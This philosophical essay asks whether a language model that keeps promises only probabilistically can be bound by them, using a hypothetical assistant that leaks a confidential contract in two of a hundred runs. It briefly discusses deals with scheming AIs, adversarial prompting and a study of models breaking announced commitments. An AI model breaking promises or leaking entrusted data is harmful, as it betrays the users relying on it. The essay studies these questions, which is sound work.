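# Ought Implies Can and Whether an Unreliable Language Model Can Be Bound by Its Promises

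## What is the problem, and what does one need to know to follow it?

"Ought implies can" is the principle that an agent is obliged to do something only if it can do it. A surgeon stuck on a stopped train, for example, has no duty to be in the operating theatre at that moment. The principle bears on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they readily make promises and do not always keep them. If nobody can count on a model to keep a promise, then perhaps the model is unable to keep it in the sense relevant to the principle, and perhaps it was never obliged to.

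Suppose a law firm gives a language model assistant access to email. An employee uploads a draft contract and asks the assistant to keep it private, and the assistant promises never to share it with anyone. Later, a stranger emails to ask for a copy. The firm's engineers save the conversation at this point and run the model on it a hundred times. In ninety-eight runs the assistant declines, and in two it attaches the file. The runs differ only by a random draw. Did the assistant have an obligation to keep the document private, and did it still have that obligation in the two runs where it sent the file?

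The question matters in practice because researchers now propose making deals with AI systems. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) concerns systems whose goals conflict with their makers' goals, but which are too weak to have a good chance of seizing power and could help people stop more dangerous successors. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* discusses deals in which the AI promises to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and people promise to compensate it later. Most of the proposal is about making the human promise credible, and one commenter asked how anyone would get the AI to keep its promise when breaking it would benefit it more. Deals may not need promises, however. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research says the systems only need to respond to incentives. Unlike a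 deal that relies on incentives alone, a promise is supposed to hold after the incentive is gone.

### What a promise is

A promise is an undertaking by which one person, the promisor, intentionally takes on an obligation to another, the promisee. Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, quotes the philosopher David Owens, who uses the example of a lift home to explain how a promise differs from a prediction or a statement of intention. A driver who predicts that she will give you a lift, or says that she now intends to, only gives you information, whereas a driver who promises you a lift gives you the authority to require it. You, not she, then decide whether she must drive you.

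When the law firm's assistant says "I will not share this", the sentence could be a forecast, a report of what the assistant intends, or a promise. If it is a forecast, the engineers could make it more accurate by adding "in ninety-eight cases out of a hundred", and two leaks in a hundred runs would then confirm it. If it is a report of intention, it can be true when the assistant says it and out of date an hour later. The employee has a complaint against the assistant about each of the two leaks only if the sentence is a promise.

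A "commitment" is any undertaking about one's future conduct on which others may rely, including a promise. (Molina uses the word more narrowly, for obligations from which the person who took them on can release herself.) In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a formal version from computer science to study chatbots. They write a commitment as a tuple c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩, in which a debtor x owes a creditor y the action α once a condition φ holds, within a time window δ, unless a release ρ cancels the obligation. In the document case, the debtor is the assistant, the creditor is the employee, the action is withholding the file, the condition is that somebody asks for it, the window has no end, and the employee can grant the release.

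Philosophers disagree about where the obligation to keep a promise comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) sorts the theories into several families. On "normative power" views, such as Owens's, people have the power to bind themselves by saying so because having this power serves their interests. On conventionalist views, which go back to Hobbes and Hume, the promise or its force depends on a social practice of promising. The argument about unreliable models does not depend on which family is right, since all of them must account for cases where the promisor turns out to be unable to do what they promised.

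The classic list of what it takes to promise comes from Searle (1965), in *What is a Speech Act?*, who gave nine conditions for a sincere promise. Some concern communication in general: speaker and hearer understand the language, nobody is joking or acting under threat, and the speaker means the hearer to recognise what the words are for. The rest are particular to promising:

- The speaker talks about a future act of his own. Refraining counts as an act, so a promise never to share a document qualifies.
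- The hearer would prefer the act to its omission, and the speaker believes so.
- It is not obvious to both of them that the speaker will do it anyway.
- The speaker intends to do it.
- The speaker intends the words to put him under an obligation to do it. Searle calls this the essential condition.

Under Searle's condition about obviousness, a promise has a point only when it is not already obvious that the speaker will do what is promised. Some doubt about what the speaker would otherwise do is therefore a normal part of promising rather than a defect in it.

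Sources disagree about whether a speaker must be able to do what they promise. Tang and colleagues, who cite Searle's later books, hold that a promise presupposes this ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* first limits promises to what is in the future and under the speaker's control, but then offers a weaker condition, that one cannot promise what both parties can plainly see to be impossible. The condition in Searle's 1965 paper is weaker still. A sincere speaker must believe that he can do the act, and Searle does not list this separately because he thinks the intention to do it entails the belief. If promising requires actual ability, an assistant that lacks it has made no promise, whatever words it used. If belief is enough, the assistant has made a real promise that it cannot keep, and one needs a further principle, such as "ought implies can", to decide whether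 it owes anything.

### How a model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe the steps in *Where is the Mind?*. The model turns each token in the text so far into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and other layers process the result at each position. The model then converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats the procedure.

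The probabilities come from raw scores by a standard formula. If option i has score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

where the sum runs over all the options and T is a number called the temperature. A low temperature widens the differences between the options and a high one flattens them. As T approaches zero, the model picks the highest-scoring option every time.

In a simplified version of the document case, the model has just two options, keeping the promise and breaking it, and keeping it scores 4 points higher. (Real models choose among many thousands of tokens, and sending a file takes many of them.) At T = 1, the odds of keeping the promise are exp(4) to 1, or about 55 to 1, which is a probability of about 98%. At T = 0.7, the odds rise to about 303 to 1 and the probability to about 99.7%. If the model has promised never to send the document, even a small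 chance of breaking the promise adds up over repeated requests. Over fifty independent requests, the chance that the model withholds the document every time is about 40% at T = 1 and about 85% at T = 0.7.

Whether an assistant keeps its word depends partly on its temperature, which someone else usually sets. Tang and colleagues set it to 0.7 for the four openly available models they tested. They could not change it for the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, because the company's interface fixed it.

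The context is all the text the model has when it produces its next output, including the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents and incoming messages. The model's earlier promise is part of the context too, and it can influence what happens later only if it is still there or something else carries it forward.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to each situation. A model with a fixed temperature has a policy because each context determines the probability of every option, even though nobody can predict which option a given draw will produce. For example, part of the assistant's policy is to decline with probability 0.98 when a stranger asks for the contract.

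There are three reasons why a model may keep a promise on one occasion and break it on another. The first is sampling, which explains the results of the law firm's experiment, where the text was the same in all hundred runs. The second is a change of context, such as a long exchange about other things or different instructions from the operator, which shifts the scores themselves. The third is adversarial prompting, in which somebody writes input to make the model act against its instructions or undertakings. The model processes this input like any other context, but the person writing it is looking for whichever text does the most damage, so the average over ordinary conversations is a poor guide to what that person will find.

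The following figures apply the formula to the two-option case, with invented score gaps:

| Situation | Score gap in favour of keeping | Kept at T = 1 | Kept at T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original conversation | 4 | 98.2% | 99.7% |
| A long, distracting conversation | 1 | 73.1% | 80.7% |
| A skilful attack | −3 | 4.7% | 1.4% |

Lowering the temperature helps in the first two rows and hurts in the last. It reduces randomness, and once an attacker has made the scores favor breaking the promise, the model keeps it only occasionally, by chance. An operator therefore cannot make an assistant more trustworthy by adjusting the temperature alone.

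### Who promises, and whether it means it

It is not straightforward to say what "the assistant", the debtor in the commitment, is. The candidates Beckmann and Butlin list are the model itself (the abstract function that the trained weights define), the physical instance (a piece of hardware running that function) and the virtual instance (the model as it takes part in a single conversation, on whatever hardware). They favour the virtual instance, along with two newer views that give a role to the persona a model adopts. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers a "quasi-agent" bound to the thread of a conversation. If the debtor is a virtual instance or a quasi-agent of this kind, and the firm's model leaks the contract in a separate conversation with somebody else, the one that leaks is not the one that promised. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, whom Beckmann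 and Butlin criticise, thinks there is too little connection between one computational step and the next for any lasting speaker to exist. They answer that the attention layers carry a great deal of information forward from token to token. That seems a fair answer for a single conversation, but attention does not carry information between separate conversations.

Philosophers also dispute whether a model can mean what it says. A person who mumbles "I promise" while asleep has promised nothing, and some philosophers think the same is true of a model that produces those words. Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that models learn only statistical associations and cannot grasp causes, which they would need to do to understand other minds. He adds that speech acts such as promising require intentions about the hearer's mind. If he is right,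 a model cannot meet Searle's condition that the speaker means to be recognised as binding himself. Tiehen grants that his starting point, which he takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is controversial, and he has to explain away models' fairly good results on tests of understanding other minds. Other philosophers attribute beliefs and even intentions to models. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* presents a choice between denying that chatbots really speak and broadening our notion of responsibility to include them.

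The argument from unreliability sets both disputes aside by assuming that the model is one agent and that it means what it says. These are generous assumptions, and without them the model may not have made a promise at all, whether it is reliable or not.

### The argument

1. An agent has an obligation to do something only if it can do it.
2. In the sense of "can" that matters, an agent can do only what it would do reliably.
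3. A model does not reliably do what it promised.
4. So a model has no obligation to keep its promises.
5. If promises cannot put an agent under an obligation, that agent cannot be a party to an agreement.
6. So a model cannot be a party to an agreement.

For some promises, (1) is enough by itself. Tang and colleagues study what they call empty commitments, such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that has no scheduler and will not run again until the user writes. Such a chatbot cannot send the reminder in any sense. In the document case, however, withholding a file takes no special tool, and the assistant withheld it in ninety-eight runs out of a hundred. We need (2) to conclude from two leaks that the assistant cannot keep its promise, and (2) is much less obvious than (1). Still, (2) has some plausibility. A beginner who opens one lock in fifty can, in a way, pick locks, but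 he should not promise to get you into your flat tonight. Promising seems to require a more dependable kind of ability, sometimes called promise-level ability.

Whether (3) is true depends on the model, the promise and the circumstances. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine leading models play simple one-shot games. The models departed from their publicly announced actions in about 56.6% of scenarios, which is far from reliable. But the games were designed to offer openings for deviation, so we can't apply the figure to an assistant managing a contract. An assistant that keeps its word 98% of the time fails (3) only if 98% is too little, and the argument so far doesn't set a threshold.

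There is also a gap between (4) and (6). At most, premises (1) to (3) release a model from the promises it does not reliably keep. But (5) applies only if no promise can bind the model, which is a much stronger claim. A model that cannot reliably keep secrets from determined strangers might still reliably answer in French, and it could then be a party to an agreement to do so. Failing to keep one promise may excuse an agent on that occasion without exempting it from being held to its word in general.

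And (2) also applies to people. By the same reasoning, someone who broke his promises often enough would no longer be obliged to keep them, and each new failure would strengthen his defence.

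## Does "ought" imply "can", and in which sense of "can"?

*An Empirical Refutation of ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016) rejects premise (1), but lists Kant, Sidgwick, Moore and Parfit among the many philosophers who accept it. Its supporters do not all mean the same thing by "can" or by "implies". These differences matter because premise (2) relies on an unusually demanding sense of "can".

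### An exact statement

Vranas (2018), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey*, carefully formulates "ought implies can" to mean that if an agent has an obligation at a given time to do something, then at that time the agent has both the ability and the opportunity to do it.

Vranas uses "ability" to mean skills, physical and mental capacities, and knowledge, and "opportunity" to mean a situation that lets the agent use them. Other philosophers similarly distinguish general from specific ability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* illustrates with a tennis player. A trained player who is miles from any court and has no racquet still has the general ability to serve. She also has the specific ability when she is at the service line with a racquet and ball. Vranas's principle requires specific ability, so the surgeon on the stopped train has no duty to be in the operating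 theatre, however skilled she is.

Because Vranas counts knowledge as part of "can", he does not think a chance of succeeding by luck is enough. Suppose you have forgotten the ten-digit combination to your safe and cannot find it out. You can dial any ten digits, including the right ones, so you might open it by chance. But Vranas denies that you can open the safe without forcing it, and so he denies that you have an obligation to, even if you promised.

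The obligation in question is objective, meaning it depends on the facts and not on what the agent believes. The philosopher Yishai Cohen explains that this restriction is needed because people who have good reason to believe, falsely, that they can do something may have a subjective obligation that they cannot fulfil. For example, a man who promised somebody a lift is in this position if his car disappeared overnight and he has not yet looked outside. Vranas also restricts the principle to "pro tanto" obligations, which carry weight but may be outweighed by others.

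The phrase "at that same time" means that an agent has an obligation at a given moment only if, as things then stand, the agent can still do the thing later. If you promise at noon to run in tomorrow's marathon, and an accident at five leaves you paralysed, you have the obligation from noon until five and not afterwards. Somebody who speaks no French today may already be able, in this sense, to give a speech in French next summer, because there is time to learn. In the document case, suppose that a week after the promise the firm's engineers install a rule that attaches the contract to every outgoing email, and the assistant can neither block the rule nor stop the emails. On Vranas's principle, the assistant had an obligation to withhold the contract for that week and lost it when the rule took effect.

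There is also disagreement about how tight the link is:

- Vranas takes it to be conceptual. An obligation to do the impossible is ruled out in the way that two people cannot each be taller than the other.
- R. M. Hare took ability to be a presupposition. If you cannot do something, the question whether you ought to do it does not arise.
- One can also read the slogan as a moral requirement not to demand the impossible of people.

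Either of the first two would support the step from "the assistant cannot keep its promise" to "it has no obligation to". The moral requirement would not, at least without further argument, because it forbids the employee from insisting, and a person can refrain from insisting on something that is still owed.

### Arguments for the principle

One argument for the principle that "ought" implies "can" is based on blame. Somebody who fails in an obligation has normally done wrong and may deserve blame. But it would be unfair to blame a man for missing an airport pickup when he is in hospital after a car crash. On this argument, he did nothing wrong and so had no obligation at the time. The weakness is that people can do wrong without deserving blame. A guest who takes somebody else's coat by an honest mistake has done something he ought not to have done, but we excuse him. A defender of the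 argument therefore has to show that inability cancels the wrong and doesn't merely excuse it.

Another argument appeals to the purpose of "ought". In *Does ought imply can?*, Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017) suggest that people understand obligations as constraints that regulate behaviour, and that it would be rather incoherent for a constraint to be in force when it cannot have any effect. This is persuasive for a person deciding what to do next, but "ought" has other uses. A promisee may want to know what he was entitled to, and the promisor's inability less obviously settles that question.

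Vranas relies mainly on how obligations end. An obligation to phone me by midnight ends at midnight, and the principle explains this because you can no longer phone me by then. The obligation also ends if you phone at four in the afternoon, which looks harder to explain, since you could phone again before midnight. Vranas answers that satisfying an obligation means making a proposition true, in this case that you phone me by midnight. After your four o'clock call, it is settled that you did, and you cannot make it true again. A critic could reply that discharge ends one obligation and the deadline ends the other, without mentioning ability. The two accounts have different implications only when somebody loses the ability to keep a promise before the deadline and has not yet kept it.

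Vranas aims to extend the principle to conditional obligations. Suppose you have an obligation to vaccinate me tomorrow if you synthesise a vaccine today. You might be unable to synthesise one, and so unable to vaccinate me. The usual principle does not apply here, because it covers only unconditional obligations. Vranas proposes that an agent has an obligation only at times when the agent can obey it, which means ensuring that it is not violated. You violate this obligation only if you make the vaccine and then fail to give it to me, so you can obey it even if you never make any.

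The assistant's promise has the same form: if anyone asks for the contract, it will not hand it over. It breaks the promise only if somebody asks and it sends the file, so it obeys by doing nothing in a week without requests. But it can't control who asks, so whether it can obey depends on whether it can withhold the file when someone does.

### Broken appointments and unpaid debts

Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon at a place half an hour's drive away. He decides he would rather not go and stays at home until 11:45, so he can no longer get there by noon. If inability ends obligation, Adams seems to have got out of his promise by staying at home.

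A defender of the principle can accept that Adams has no obligation at 11:45 to be at lunch at noon and still fault him for missing it. Adams had the obligation until 11:30, the last moment he could have left in time. On Vranas's definitions, an agent violates an obligation to visit someone if and only if he does not visit, so Adams violates the obligation he had at 11:30 even though he no longer has it at 11:45. He is to blame for staying at home when he could have left. Vranas treats a harder case the same way. Paul, who was then rich, promised his daughter a Manhattan apartment if she ever earned a doctorate. She has just earned one, but he recently gambled away his fortune. Vranas holds that Paul has no obligation to buy the apartment today, because he cannot.

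Debts are a harder case for the principle. A bankrupt who owes £10,000 and has nothing still owes £10,000. The natural reply is that he owes the debt but has no obligation to pay it today. His obligation is to pay if he comes into money, and he can meet it, since he can make sure that he does not both have the money and keep it. The reply works, but it is odd to say that one obligation has lapsed and another has taken its place when the creditor's claim is for £10,000 both before and after the bankruptcy.

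The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong went further in 1984 and argued that "ought" implies "can" only conversationally. Someone who says "I ate some of the biscuits" suggests that he left a few, but he can add "in fact, I ate them all" without contradicting himself. Similarly, telling a courier that he ought to deliver a package by four suggests that he can, because there is normally no point in urging people to do what they can't. The speaker can withdraw that suggestion, since "he ought to deliver it by four, but he won't be able to" doesn't sound contradictory. If this is right, premise (1) is false, and the argument about unreliable models fails. The defender will answer that "ought" in the courier sentence just means "was supposed to". Both sides are relying on their own linguistic intuitions, so several groups of researchers asked other people for theirs.

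### What ordinary speakers judge

Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, ran eight online experiments with American participants. In the first, 80 people read that Walter had promised to pick up Brown from the airport but could not, because of either a serious car accident or clinical depression. They chose among four statements that combined "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". Of those who read about the accident, 80% chose "obligated but not able", as did 88% of those who read about the depression. The result held when "ought" or "duty" replaced "obligated", when a man by a pond had been paralysed since birth (95%), and when no human could have swum fast enough to save a drowning child (95%).

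Participants judged blame differently from obligation. In the last experiment, 85% said that Walter was obligated but unable, while 97% of a separate group said that he was unable and not blameworthy. Buckwalter and Turri conclude that common-sense morality rejects "ought implies can" and may accept "blame implies can". They suspect that philosophers who find the original principle obvious are trying to excuse blameless people by denying that they had any obligation.

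The depression case is relevant to models because people are slow to see an inability when no physical obstacle is in the way, and nothing physical stops the assistant from withholding the contract. Only 32% of those who read the depression case agreed that Walter was "literally unable" to go, whereas everyone who read about the accident did. Those who read the depression case also blamed him far more (4.49 versus 1.95 on a seven-point scale).

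Kurthy and colleagues thought that the wording had produced the main result. People could choose "obligated, but not able" because Walter first took on an obligation and later lost the ability to meet it, even if they didn't think he was still obligated at the end. They repeated the Walter experiment with 123 people. With the original wording, 88% chose "obligated, but not able". When the options read "obligated, even if not able" and "not obligated, because not able", only 5% chose the first. In another test, they asked people who had chosen "obligated, but not able" whether they meant that Walter was still under the obligation after the accident, and 23 out of 31 said no.

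They then slightly rewrote four of the original scenarios and asked a clearer question, whether the person is *still* obligated "under these circumstances". The figures below are the shares of respondents who said the obligation remained.

| Scenario | Original design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to fetch a friend, then a car accident | 80% | 1% |
| Playground worker paralysed near broken glass | 88–98% | 14% |
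| Lifeguard who can reach only one of two swimmers | 93% | 21% |
| Bystander suddenly paralysed as a child drowns | 88% | 27% |

Dropping the "because" and "even if" clauses from the playground case made almost no difference (84% denied the obligation without them and 88% with them), so the clauses do not seem to have pushed people the other way there. A better reply to Kurthy and colleagues is that they re-ran only the sudden paralysis by the pond. Their explanation, that people had an earlier obligation in mind, does not fit the man who had been paralysed all his life.

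Unlike these people, Adams is to blame for being unable to keep his promise to meet Brown at noon. In *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016) asked participants to rate, from −50 to 50, whether it was still true at 11:45 that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon. Kurthy and colleagues report that 60% answered above the midpoint, whereas most people gave answers in line with the principle when the cause was something like an unexpected breakdown. In a second experiment, among participants who denied that the man could keep his promise, judgments that he ought to keep it correlated with blaming him (0.24) but hardly at all with how firmly they denied that he could (0.07). This suggests that people say "he ought to" partly in order to blame. But Kurthy and colleagues reanalysed the third experiment and found that "ought"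 judgments did correlate with "can" judgments there (0.32), so the question remains open.

Turri later tried to avoid the problem of wording by having people mark a timeline. In one of three experiments in Turri, *How “Ought” Exceeds but Implies “Can”*, 118 people read about Alex, who has promised to deliver a document by four o'clock. In one version he must start driving by three to arrive on time, and in the other he can email it right up to four. Participants dragged bars along the timeline to show how long various statements stayed true. In the driving version, the average bar for "Alex can still deliver the document by 4pm" ended at about 3:16, the bar for its being worthwhile to encourage him ended at about 3:17, and the bar for his responsibility ended at about 4:09.

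Vranas and his critic disagree about this case, in which the ability is lost before the deadline. On average, the participants agreed with the critic that the responsibility lasts until the deadline. Turri's other experiments gave similar results. When Alex's sister tells him that he ought to deliver the package, people agree about as strongly that she is describing a moral obligation when delivery is impossible as when it is just possible (5.08 and 4.88 out of 7), but they are less inclined to think she is encouraging him when it is impossible (4.33 against 5.83). Turri develops Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion and argues that "ought" requires ability when it is used to encourage someone, but not when it is used to describe a responsibility.

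Van Inwagen (2018) asks, in the abstract of his lecture *Does 'Ought' Imply 'Can'?*, what such a survey implies for the truth of the principle. The answer depends on the version. If the principle is supposed to follow from the meanings of "ought" and "can", competent speakers who knowingly apply "ought" to the impossible are evidence against it, though it is hard to say what they knowingly did when a change of wording moves the result from 88% to 5%. If the principle is a moral requirement, a survey is evidence of what people think is fair, and they could be wrong. The stories also concern people who could not perform the act in question at all, at least by the end, so they don't test what people think about a promisor who could perform it and usually would.

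### What remains when the act is impossible

One participant in Kurthy and colleagues' promise study insisted that Walter was still obligated, explaining that "notice should be sent and a proxy should be appointed". Others thought that the paralysed playground worker should call out to the children. The researchers treat these answers as a change of subject because they concern a different act from the one in the question. They are right about the survey, but the participants had noticed something important about promises.

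When a promisor cannot do what he promised, he can often still do something for the promisee, and the promise gives him a reason to. He can warn the promisee before the deadline. Adams cannot be at lunch by noon, but he can phone at 11:45 so that Brown can order without him. A promisor may also be able to send a substitute, if the promisee cares about the result and not who brings it about. Afterwards, he can explain, apologise and make up some of the loss. Paul's daughter studied for years with his promise in mind. Paul cannot buy her the apartment, but he can tell her so at once and put money aside for her if he ever has any again.

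"Ought implies can" applies to each of these duties separately. Walter has no duty to phone from the ambulance while he is unconscious, but he may acquire one when he wakes up. A promisor who caused his own inability also has more to make good than one whose car broke down. This helps to explain why Vranas's verdict on Paul is less lenient than it first sounds. Paul is free of an obligation he could not have met anyway, but he still has to answer for the gambling.

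### What follows for a model

The principle does release a model from some of its promises, such as a chatbot's promise to send a reminder when it has no scheduler. The chatbot can still tell the user that no reminder will come, and it ought to do so if it can have obligations at all. But a model cannot free itself from a promise simply by making the act impossible. An assistant that deletes its note of a promise, and then has no way of knowing about the promise, is in the same position as Adams at 11:45.

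The contract case is different because the assistant does not lack a tool it needs. Vranas's principle ties obligation to what the agent can do at the time, and the hundred runs are identical up to the first random draw. Just before that draw, the assistant either can withhold the file in all hundred runs or cannot in any of them. It therefore cannot have been obliged to withhold the file in the ninety-eight runs where it did so and free of that obligation in the two where it sent the file. Once the file has gone, the assistant can no longer withhold it, but the same kind of inability arises in Adams's lunch case.

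A supporter of premise (2) could claim that the assistant was unable to decline in all hundred runs and did so in ninety-eight of them by luck. The forgotten combination shows that a lucky success is not enough for ability. But a person dialling ten digits at random has one chance in ten billion of getting the combination right, whereas the assistant declines forty-nine times out of fifty. "Ought implies can" excludes obligations to do the impossible, but it does not specify how likely success must be for an agent to count as able.

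## How reliable must an ability be before one can promise to use it?

A hopeless darts player may hit the bull's-eye once in his life. It was possible for him to hit it, but he can't hit it in the ordinary sense, and he would almost certainly miss if you asked him to do it again. The philosopher Anthony Kenny used examples like this in the 1970s to argue that ability is more than possibility. In the usual logic of possibility, whatever happens is possible, so if ability were just possibility, a single fluke would prove ability. The same logic has a rule that if "A or B" is possible, then A is possible or B is possible. Kenny argued that ability breaks this rule, using the example of a pack of cards lying face down. You can draw a card that is either red or black on request, but you can't draw a red one on request, or a black one. Kittle (2021), in *How (Not) To Think About the Sense of ‘Able’*,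 calls Kenny's objection powerful and mentions several more complicated logics of ability designed to avoid it.

You will draw a red card about half the time whether or not you are trying to, so even a fairly high success rate doesn't show ability if the successes have nothing to do with what you are trying to do. The law firm's engineers could check whether this is true of their assistant by deleting the employee's request and the assistant's promise from the saved conversation and running it another hundred times. If the assistant then sends the file in thirty runs instead of two, the promise made a difference, and the ninety-eight refusals were not luck in the way that drawing a red card is.

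### Levels of ability

In *Agents' abilities*, Mele (2003) distinguishes a simple ability to do something, an ability to do it intentionally, and a more reliable ability that he associates with promising to do it. Anyone who can roll a die has the simple ability to roll a six. An amateur basketball player who makes four out of ten free throws can make them intentionally, because his successes are due to skill. But he shouldn't promise a child that he'll make the next one, though he could promise to pass her the ball, because he manages that practically every time.

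As the forgotten combination showed, Vranas's version of "ought implies can" requires more than simple ability, but it does not mention promise-level ability, the kind one needs for a promise. Premise (2), that an agent can do only what it would do reliably, replaces the ordinary "can" with something close to promise-level ability, and this change needs an argument.

Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, offers a definition that makes reliability part of ability from the start. An agent has the ability to do something if and only if she does it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. If I is the number of those situations and P is the number in which she succeeds, her "modal success rate" is

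v = P/I

Jaster distinguishes this rate from the agent's track record, which covers only what actually happened and is only evidence of the rate. The firm's hundred runs are a short track record. They included two leaks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 7% for the true leak rate.

The definition sets no fixed threshold, because the relevant situations and the required proportion of successes depend on the context in which somebody ascribes the ability. Jaster also lets some performances count for more than others. We may judge a pianist by her best performance, a hedge fund manager by his average, and an emergency doctor mainly by how bad the worst outcomes are. A promise of secrecy resembles the doctor's case, because refusing many requests for the secret does not make up for leaking it once.

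Jaster's definition counts only situations in which the agent intends to do the thing at the time. If a friend promises on Monday to help you move house and on Saturday decides to stay in bed, he was still able to help. Jaster does not count his change of mind against his ability, but it does lower his keep rate, the share of occasions on which he does what he said he would do. A friend who never turns up because he can't be bothered has a keep rate of zero but is still able to carry boxes. Premise (2) is therefore false as it stands. At best, its supporter can say that an agent can do only what it would reliably succeed in doing if it intended to.

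It is hard to say whether the assistant's two leaks count against its ability to withhold the file. A random draw near the start of a reply may produce "Certainly" instead of "Sorry", after which the rest of the reply follows naturally and the assistant sends the file. One could call this a change of mind, which would not count against the ability, or a slip, which would make the assistant's success rate 98%. Either way, it would be strange to say that the assistant cannot withhold the file.

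On Jaster's view, a failure does remove the ability when the agent can't form the intention to act. A woman in a coma would raise her arm if she intended to, but she can't form that intention while she is in the coma. There are no relevant situations in which she intends to raise it, so I is zero and she has no success rate. Something similar happens if the assistant's promise drops out of its context and nothing else carries it forward. The assistant may still withhold the file for other reasons, but it can't set out to keep a promise it has no trace of.

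### A secret with a 43% chance of getting out

Kittle quotes Peter van Inwagen as holding that a promise is defective if the person making it does not believe that he is able to keep it. This is true for several senses of "able", and van Inwagen proposes that the strongest of them is the one that matters for free will. Kittle replies that there may be no strongest sense. Suppose Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. Neither ability entails the other. Similarly, one language model might keep secrets well in short conversations and badly in long ones, while another does the reverse. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a model's ability is good enough for a promise without specifying the circumstances in which the model will have to keep that promise.

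Mele (2004), in *Can Libertarians Make Promises?*, discusses van Inwagen's best-known case about promising. Van Inwagen imagines that he knows a damaging fact about a friend. He also knows, perhaps because God told him, that exactly two futures are possible, one in which he tells the press and one in which he keeps silent. The probability that he tells is 0.43, and the probability that he keeps silent is 0.57. These probabilities are objective, so they do not merely reflect his ignorance of some hidden cause that will settle the matter. Can he promise his friend that he will keep silent?

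In debates about free will, libertarians hold that people sometimes act freely, and that they could not do so if the past and the laws of nature settled everything they did. Mele reports that van Inwagen, himself a libertarian, contends that libertarians who know that they are free cannot sincerely promise to do something if they assume that they would do it freely. This is an awkward result for libertarians.

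Mele finds van Inwagen's support for this claim problematic. He agrees that promising raises a challenge for libertarians, but he thinks the challenge needs a different motivation, and he develops one of three possible answers to it. He calls the ability that free action requires "freedom-level ability". Exercising it suitably would make an action free if every other condition were already met. Distinguishing this ability from the one that promising requires lets us ask whether an agent who lacks the ability to promise silence might still keep silent freely. Mele also points out that an indeterministic world can contain future events with a probability of 1. If a particle happens to decay and its decay triggers a bomb, the explosion may be certain from then on, although nothing determined that the particle would decay. Similarly, it could be open whether someone makes a promise, but practically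 certain that she keeps it once she has made it.

Van Inwagen seems unable to promise silence in his example largely because his probability of keeping silent, 0.57, is so low. Suppose that God had given him a probability of 0.9999 instead. There would still be an objective chance that he talks, but it would be smaller than the risks people normally ignore when they promise things, such as illness or forgetting, and most friends would gladly accept his promise.

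Making a promise can also change the probability of keeping it. If van Inwagen has a 0.57 chance of keeping silent before he says anything, giving his word may raise that chance, which is partly why someone would ask him to promise. The case is troubling only if 0.57 already includes this effect. A promise can have the same effect on a language model as long as it is still in the model's context, so finding out whether the model can promise requires measuring how often it keeps the promise under that condition.

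### Replaying the same moment

Van Inwagen's more general worry is that an undetermined choice is a matter of chance and so not really up to the person who makes it. He imagines that Alice is deciding whether to lie, that the past and the laws of nature don't determine what she will do, and that she lies. A thousand times, God then returns the universe to exactly its state before her decision and lets events run again.

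Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, sets out the argument step by step:

1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, she will lie in some replays and not in others, and the proportion of lies will almost certainly settle down to a definite number. In Buchak's example, she lies 35 times in 100 replays, 326 times in 1,000 and 3,076 times in 10,000.
2. If the proportion settles at about 30%, there was a 30% chance that Alice would lie on each occasion, including the original one.
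3. If an act has a definite probability at a given time, it is not a free act at that time.
4. So Alice did not lie freely.

Speaks (2009), in *van Inwagen's criticism of agent-causal theories*, clarifies the step from the replays back to the original decision. If you were about to watch replay number 5,087, you would surely think it was random whether Alice would lie. But the original decision differs from that replay only in having come earlier, and God's repeating it afterwards can't affect the original.

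Buchak rejects the first step. Van Inwagen expects the proportion to settle because of the law of large numbers, but that law applies only to events that already have a definite probability, and the argument is supposed to establish that Alice's choice has one. The story allows a sequence in which Alice lies once, tells the truth 9 times, lies 90 times, tells the truth 900 times, and so on. The proportion of lies would then swing between about 1/11 and 10/11 forever. Pruss (2022) likewise lists three possible results: the proportion never settles, it settles between 0 and 1, or every choice is the same.

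Buchak's objection may work for Alice, but it does not help the assistant. She says van Inwagen only assumed that there was a definite chance, but the assistant has one by design, because the program samples from the model's probabilities. When the engineers save the conversation and run it a hundred times, they do something close to what God does in the story. However, sampling programs usually calculate their "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed. A replay of the entire universe would restore the seed too, so the assistant would do the same thing each time. The engineers restore the text and the model but let the seed vary, so their runs are identical only up to the first draw.

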